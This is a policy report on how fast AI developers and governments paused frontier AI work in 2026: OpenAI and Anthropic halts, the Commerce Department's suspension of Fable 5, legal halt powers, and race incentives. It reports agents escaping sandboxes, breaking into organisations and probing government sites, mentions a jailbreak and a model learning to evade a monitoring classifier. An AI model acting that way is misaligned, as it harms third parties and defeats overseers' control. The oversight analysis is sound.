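| OpenAI: inference with code or internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face attack | "Immediately" | Varied by workload | Each workload passes a security review | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models intended for release | The attack and rising capabilities | Not published | Two weeks | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI's word, without dates |
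| OpenAI: largest RL run | Same | Not published | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Results of cyber tests | About a day | Varied by workload | Work meets the standard | Public post on 7 August; White House official knew of a delay |
| OpenAI: RL and internal inference with frontier models | Research model reached the internet | Same day to five days | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October | "Additional safeguards" | Pause public by 25 September; end date is OpenAI's word |
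| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | Signs of internet access in old transcripts | Same day, 23 July | Brief for internal tests, several weeks for external ones | Live monitoring, new rules for partners | Anthropic's word, with dates |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Same incidents | Not published | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier or manual review | Anthropic's word, without dates |
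| Anthropic: pre-training of the next model | No incident | Does not apply | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher security and alignment standards | Share prospectus and essay; original date is Anthropic's word |

### Emergency stops

OpenAI's halt to tool-using inference in July, its stop in September and Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity tests were emergency measures. Staff had evidence that agents had gone where they should not have, and they wanted to stop it immediately.

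Anthropic gave the most precise account. It began reviewing old test transcripts on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cybersecurity tests without waiting for proof. By the next day it had identified all three break-ins. The review eventually covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

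This decision was fast, but it was easier than halting training because a short gap in testing does little harm to a model under development. It also came about three months after the earliest break-in. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external tests after a pause of several weeks. Before each test, partners must now confirm that the sandbox is sealed and let the model try to break out under supervision. They must also state in the instructions what the model may and may not touch. The internal tests had restarted earlier, but Anthropic did not give the date.

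OpenAI's September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Sources give different dates for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September, while other reports put it on 20 September. The later date fits a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, in which OpenAI wrote that it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's "2" may therefore be a typo for "20".

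The public learned of the pause later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI decided to halt on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Both accounts can be true if the company stopped the affected run on 20 September and extended the pause to its other frontier work five days later, in which case the wider pause lasted only six days. If OpenAI stopped everything on 20 September, it acted on the day of the incident and told nobody outside the company for five days. These two possibilities give considerably different response times, and OpenAI's count of 11 days does not show which is correct.

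OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It sent teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training. OpenAI itself decided when these measures were sufficient. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

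### A stop that a test result triggered

The Astra restrictions fall between an emergency and a planned delay. Nothing had escaped, but in early August OpenAI's tests showed such a large advance in hacking ability that the company could not rule out what it calls a Critical level. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

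OpenAI reached that conclusion on the evening of 6 August. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI had made part of the decision years earlier in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023 that sets out what to do when a model becomes dangerous. Forlini reported that the policy committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level until it had worked out protections.

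OpenAI imposed the restrictions 25 days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. This is the best evidence in the record that a developer can act before it is certain. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). That confirms the plan, but not which jobs stopped or when.

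### Planned delays

A planned delay shows little about how quickly a company could respond to a dangerous event, because no such event prompts it. The company chooses when to start, saves its work and reassigns its staff. A planned delay may still be more useful than an emergency stop for slowing progress, since it can affect bigger training runs for longer.

OpenAI's two-week RL pause looks more like a planned delay than an emergency stop. In August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's test results. In September, however, it wrote that it had paused certain frontier training after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen its systems. It had announced the pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, and did not publish the first or last day. If the pause began after 20 July, when OpenAI linked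 its models to the attack, it must have started by 4 August.

The hold on the largest RL run lasted longer. It is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted this run or only postponed it, because the company called the run "planned" on 18 August and later wrote that it had "restarted" it. If the hold also began after 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days. During the hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and tests to see how the model behaved and to gather evidence that it was aligned.

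Anthropic's pause of its higher-risk RL environments had a similar purpose. The company told Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It had to build a special version of its classifier for training, because a model that earns rewards while being monitored could learn to evade the classifier. By 31 August it had resumed most of its RL. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

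Anthropic disclosed its largest delay in two stages. On 26 October, it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported from the prospectus that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

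The two disclosures very probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pre-training of one new frontier model and give the security of the weights as a main reason, and the six weeks in one is consistent with "more than a month" in the other. The prospectus also appeared just before the original start date and described the choice as recent. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reached the same conclusion, calling the disclosures "same fact, two audiences". The main difference is that Amodei also wanted time to improve the model's alignment, which Hindustan Times did not mention, but that could be a second reason for the same decision. Counting the disclosures as separate pauses would make Anthropic's record look better than it is.

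If the two are the same, the newspaper's description of a "training pause" is misleading, because Anthropic postponed a run it had not yet begun and so had no state to save or job to end.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that during the delay the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

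The prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors in a prospectus. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so any estimate of the delay's length still relies on Anthropic's account of its own plans.

### What kept running

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. According to Forlini, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and customer product work during its two-week pause. OpenAI did not announce a stop to pre-training in either of its posts about the August restrictions. Anthropic paused only the riskier part of its RL and kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and, after deciding to postpone its next pre-training run, new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9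 November.

Most of the pauses barely affected the internal use of models, which drives self-improvement. Anthropic's delay postpones a future generation of models, but the company can keep using its existing ones for research until January. OpenAI's July halt did interrupt internal research, but only for runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and the company began restoring access soon afterwards.

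OpenAI's September pause came closest to breaking the cycle in which models help build their successors, because it covered internal inference with frontier models as well as RL. Researchers temporarily lost the models most useful for that work. If capability doubles every 120 days, stopping all progress for 11 days delays a gain of about 7%. The real effect was probably smaller, since staff could still analyse results, plan experiments and perhaps use older models.

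Stopping all frontier training and internal use would be a much larger undertaking, and neither company's record shows how long it would take. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

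## How a government orders a halt

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. By ten that night, the company had switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. These were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

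### From launch to shutdown

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies contact senior officials |
| 12 June, daytime | Officials press Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
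| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The warning reached the government almost by accident. Jassy was already due to speak to White House officials about something else, and when he mentioned the flaw, they referred him to Bessent. Amazon had also told the developer, Anthropic, which judged the same information differently.

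Accounts differ on whether a 90-minute deadline came before or after the letter. Herrera and Nolan place it before, as part of an ultimatum. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, relaying Axios's reporting, places it after. In that version, the deadline passed at about 6:50 pm, and Anthropic may have finished up to three hours late.

Amazon noticed the problem two days after launch. If Jassy called during office hours, the models went offline 29 to 37 hours later. Officials took about a day to decide and prepare the order, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours. Anyone with an account could confirm the shutdown by trying to log in.

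A government starting from nothing would probably need longer than that day. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. If he is right, the government had made part of the decision in the weeks before.

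The legal instrument was also ready to use. Under the export regulations, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. Officials can even give the notice orally, as long as they confirm it in writing within two working days. Kessler said the letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though none was nearly this broad.

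### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its models to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models. The restriction on foreign persons relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under the rule, but students on visas do, as did many of Anthropic's own employees.

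Anthropic had no effective way to check the nationality of its users, who by its own account numbered in the hundreds of millions. Many people also use a model through another company's product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could be using the models this way, through a coding tool or a sales platform. Anthropic could perhaps have built a nationality check eventually, but not in one evening, so it switched the models off for everybody. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the disruption caused by the order obvious to every customer.

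The same wording would have a much smaller effect inside a laboratory. A company knows its employees' nationalities, so it could obey such an order by locking out its foreign staff while the Americans continued training the model.

### Two accounts of the talks

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of requests. In one call, Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026).

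People close to Anthropic say that until that Friday the government had given no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a threat to national security. One of them told Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that officials had helped test the model and had approved its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. These accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had, but they are consistent with the fact that the company kept the model available until the law required it to suspend access.

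Anthropic argued that the flaw was too small to justify a recall. The jailbreak, or method of getting past the model's safeguards, consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. The company said that the faults the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It wrote that applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

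Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it, although Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised the suspicion. The government has not published its analysis. When the models returned, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the testers' view, but the company had little to gain from misstating it, because the centre belongs to the department that issued the order.

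The public evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak. The officials' broader worry was what Mythos could do once any safeguard failed, and that worry could be valid even if this jailbreak was a weak example. But they had about a day to judge a technical dispute that outside experts were still debating a week later. A government that acts this fast will sometimes stop the wrong thing, and in this case customers lost the models for 18 days.

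### Whether the order was lawful

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

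The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but the order went beyond the countries covered by the section and applied to all foreigners.

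The other ground was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute links these controls to technologies that several departments have identified together, in a process that includes public comment. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that there was no interagency review, which suggests that it had not.

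A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export at all, since the user receives only answers and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its control, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the BIS website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws an analogy with the deemed export rule, which covers the source code that people write and read but not the object code that computers run, even though an expert can work out the source code from the object code. It argues that the possibility of copying a model's abilities from its answers should likewise not make a conversation a controlled release. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many of its members thought the government lacked this power.

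Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

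These doubts did not slow the halt. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic complied within hours while insisting that the government was wrong. The first lawsuit came 11 days later. The export statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A legally weak order can therefore work as fast as a strong one the first time, but the next company to receive one may go straight to court.

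### What the order left running

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the reported wording of the order did not restrict training. The company trained a new safety classifier during the shutdown. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found.

The order restricted internal use only for Anthropic's foreign employees, who could not lawfully use the two models until 26 June, when the department exempted them for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

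The discovery also depended on the model being public. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies some of its chips, but Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing a product already on sale. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested a model that existed only in its research clusters.

The June case is strong evidence that a state can withdraw a released product about a day after its maker refuses to. It is much weaker evidence that a state can stop runaway progress, which can continue without any customers.

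It did make later interventions easier. Commerce lifted the controls in return for promises that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose them, and Spencer Fane notes that it set no criteria for doing so and no process for appeal. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new models to a small group of approved partners first, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, without explicit authority from Congress. When a request is enough, the government saves the time needed to draft an order, but this works only while companies believe that an order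 would follow if they refused.

### US powers over training and internal use

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists several US laws that officials might adapt to oversee AI, with export controls and the Defense Production Act among the most promising. It also concludes that a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. None of these laws mentions stopping a training run, so an official would have to interpret one broadly to order a halt. The delays in the table are estimates based on each procedure, except the delay for export controls, which was measured using the June order.

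| US power | Trigger | Procedure | Likely delay | Main ground for challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to security | Letter to one company, effective immediately | Hours to a day | Americans working at home export nothing |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | President declares an emergency and issues an order | Days | The threat is domestic |
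| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | Order to give certain contracts priority or to allocate facilities | Days to weeks | The Act is about supply, not bans on research |
| Emergency court order | Immediate and irreparable injury, plus a valid legal claim | Sworn evidence to a federal judge | One day to several | No law forbids the training |

Export controls can reach further into a laboratory than the June order did. Lawyers disagree about whether a conversation with a model is an export, but the weights are a much clearer case. According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item. BIS could therefore tell a developer by letter that its foreign employees need a licence to work with the weights of a model still in training, and the requirement would take effect the same day. A licence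 application can then take up to 90 days under the regulations.

Such a letter would slow a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers, perhaps severely, but it would not halt the work, because American employees working on American servers export nothing. The letter to Anthropic also covered "in-country" transfers, but the regulations use that term for a change of user within a foreign country, so it does not apply to these employees. An order would reach further if the company trained its models in a data centre abroad, since sending the weights there is an export regardless of who sends them.

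**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** is the basis for most US sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the act lets him block or regulate transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could sign an order under the act in a day if his lawyers had a draft ready. Frontier developers have foreign investors, and officials might argue that these investors have an interest in the developers' property.

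The requirement of a foreign threat is harder to satisfy. If an American company's model were improving itself out of control in Virginia, the danger would be domestic, unless officials could argue that a foreign state was about to steal the model. The Act's Berman Amendment also bars controls on "informational materials." Harvard Law Review cites this as a reason to think the Act is an even weaker basis than export controls for restricting access to a model. A developer could argue that the amendment also protects the model's weights, though courts have not settled whether billions of numbers that run a program count as informational materials.

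**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of very large models disclose details of their training and safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023), but he did not use it to stop anything.

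In principle, the government could halt training indirectly by using its power to allocate facilities. It could direct a data centre's computers to its own urgent work, leaving the developer with nothing to train on. A judge would probably ask whether the government really needed the computers. The Mercatus Center argues that the Act is meant for tangible crises of supply and production, and that Biden lacked authority under it for parts of his order. If that is right, an outright ban would be even harder to defend. Many of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so officials would first have to check that they were in force.

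**Emergency court orders** are the most direct route, because a judge can order a company to stop. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The applicant must give sworn facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury, and must explain why the judge should not wait. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. In March 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and a judge barred publication within about a day.

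In that case the government had a statute that restricted nuclear secrets and allowed injunctions to protect them. No comparable federal law restricts the training of AI models. The government could argue that a dangerous run is a public nuisance, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek emergency orders against practices that unfairly injure consumers, but neither theory fits research that has not yet hurt anyone. If AI agents had broken into a company's systems, that company would have a better claim, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims to seek injunctions. The developer could reply that it never intended the break-in. Whoever seeks the injunction also needs evidence, and most of it would be on the developer's servers.

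Members of Congress have proposed a dedicated power to order a halt. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Unlike US law, the EU's AI Act has a power written for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

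Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could skip the evaluation in an emergency, provided the measure was necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

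Neither article sets a timetable. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, give its reasons and allow the provider time to grant access. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" before requesting measures. A careful evaluation would probably take weeks or months. The provider could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

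The larger obstacle is that the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern the market, so they have little effect on a model that nobody outside the company has. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble adds that a provider's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research could therefore argue that Article 93 does not apply to that model.

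Officials might still claim a say over a model's later training if the company plans to sell the model in Europe. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of training compute, which can happen before training ends. Under the Act, providers of the most capable models are also expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. But officials would be relying on general duties against an explicit exclusion, so a provider that refused to comply would have a good case.

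Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to stop a developer. The strongest existing tool is probably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They must show that the need is urgent, that existing law may not be enough and that the measure is proportionate. A minister could act within a day or so, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this power even in the COVID-19 pandemic. A developer could argue in court that a training run is not yet an emergency. An order would also apply only to work in the United Kingdom, where American companies do little of their largest training.

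China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to correct a breach, and to suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. Like the EU's law, they do not cover AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The written rules probably understate what the state can do, since Chinese regulators can act quickly against a large company and courts rarely stop them. In 2021, regulators opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York, and two days later they ordered app stores to remove its app. Like the AI rules, that order applied to a product offered to the public.

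### Serving the order, and what happens if the company refuses

A government usually serves the order on the developer. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, addressed his letter to Amodei, and Anthropic's engineers carried out the order. This is the fastest route when the company obeys, because its staff know which jobs are running and can stop them in a safe sequence. Officials don't need to understand the company's systems, but they depend on its staff to follow the order completely.

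If officials do not trust the developer, they can go to the companies that supply its computers. Once someone authorises it, a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, cancel its credentials, cut its network connections and shut down its machines within minutes. The export regulations give the provider a reason to cooperate, since they forbid anyone to store or service an item while knowing that an export violation involving it is about to occur. A court order also binds outsiders who have been told of it and are actively helping the developer to disobey. The Defense Production Act protects a supplier from claims for damages if it breaks a contract to follow a government order.

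But a cloud provider controls its machines and may not know what each one is doing. If it suspends the developer's whole account, it may take down services that hospitals or banks are using, as well as the developer's own security monitoring. If it tries to stop only the training, it may need the developer's help to find which machines are running it. A large developer also rents computers from several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips and other infrastructure, so an order to Amazon alone would leave some of its work running. Officials would have to serve all the suppliers at about the same time, or the developer could move its jobs from one to another.

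If the developer owns its data centre, officials have no outside provider to serve with a court order. They could seek an order against the company that runs the building or supplies its electricity, but cutting the power stops everything at the site at once and may destroy work done since the last checkpoint. It also doesn't delete the weights, which the developer could copy elsewhere and use again.

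Wilful violations of the export statute carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so an engineer who kept a forbidden service running could go to prison. That probably explains why Anthropic obeyed an order it considered unjustified. The Defense Production Act's penalties for breaking orders on priorities and allocation are much weaker, at most one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which would be trivial for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

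Penalties come after a violation, and a prosecution takes months. To stop a defiant company while it is still working, the government would need a court order, and then a contempt ruling if the company ignored it. A judge can impose fines that rise each day, jail executives until they comply and send US marshals to enforce the order. If the first order took two days and the contempt hearing several more, a forced halt would take perhaps a week, provided that the government had a valid legal claim. In a week, capability would grow by about 4% if it doubled every 120 days, and by about half if it doubled every 12 days.

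## Why a developer or a government that can stop the work may choose not to

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took less than five hours to obey a government order, and OpenAI began ending test runs within six hours of an alert. Neither figure includes time when people could act but choose not to, which has no limit. A developer that stops loses money and may fall behind its rivals. A government that halts its own companies may fear falling behind other countries, and its officials may have political reasons to stop one company and spare another.

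### The company's share of the loss

A company that weighs costs and benefits carefully can still pause too late for everyone else. Suppose it pauses only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a disaster that the pause would prevent, L is the loss the company itself would bear, and C is what the pause would cost it. Society would use the same rule with its own, larger loss.

| | Society | Company |
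|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster (L) | $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Expected loss at p = 0.1% | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the pause (C) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Decision | Pause | Continue |

Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, which caps the company's loss. The example uses Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing, from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The other figures are invented. The company's decision is close, because the two sides of its calculation would have been about equal at $2 trillion, a value Anthropic briefly passed on its first day of trading.

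Society would want a pause once p exceeded 0.02%, but the company would not want one until p exceeded about 0.13%. Their interests conflict only between those two values. If the danger is growing, this conflict delays the pause. If p doubled every 30 days, the company would stop about 82 days after society wanted it to, which is far longer than any of the engineering delays in the 2026 incidents.

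The founders' own money does not change the result, because they would bear the same share of the company's loss in a disaster as of the cost of a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion, or about 10% of the company. The founders might still stop earlier than the formula predicts, because a disaster could also harm them and people they care about.

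Society's losses from a pause may also differ from the company's. Revenue that moves to a rival during the pause is a loss to the company but not to society. Customers who wait longer for a useful model also lose something, and that loss does not appear in the company's accounts.

### What a pause costs Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, $2 billion is about eleven days of sales. Customers can keep using the existing models during a training pause, but the pause delays the next product. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. If a new model arrives late, customers may leave for a competitor's newer one.

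Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a pause. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and it must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. But it could afford a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi notes that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share offering and a private sale of shares have since raised more than $107 billion.

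The greater harm is to the company's competitive position. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak reports that the company also acknowledged there that its safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. thezvi reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, the company believes its survival depends most on the work that a government would most want to halt in an emergency.

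### How rivals change the decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a well-known model of this pressure. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

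A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε/n to the risk of causing a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

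s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates of real danger. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. More information does too, which Armstrong and colleagues found more surprising. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second team, so it takes more risk when that lead is narrow. A team whose lead is at least as large as e can choose total safety.

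A company can pause without losing first place only while its lead lasts. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting".

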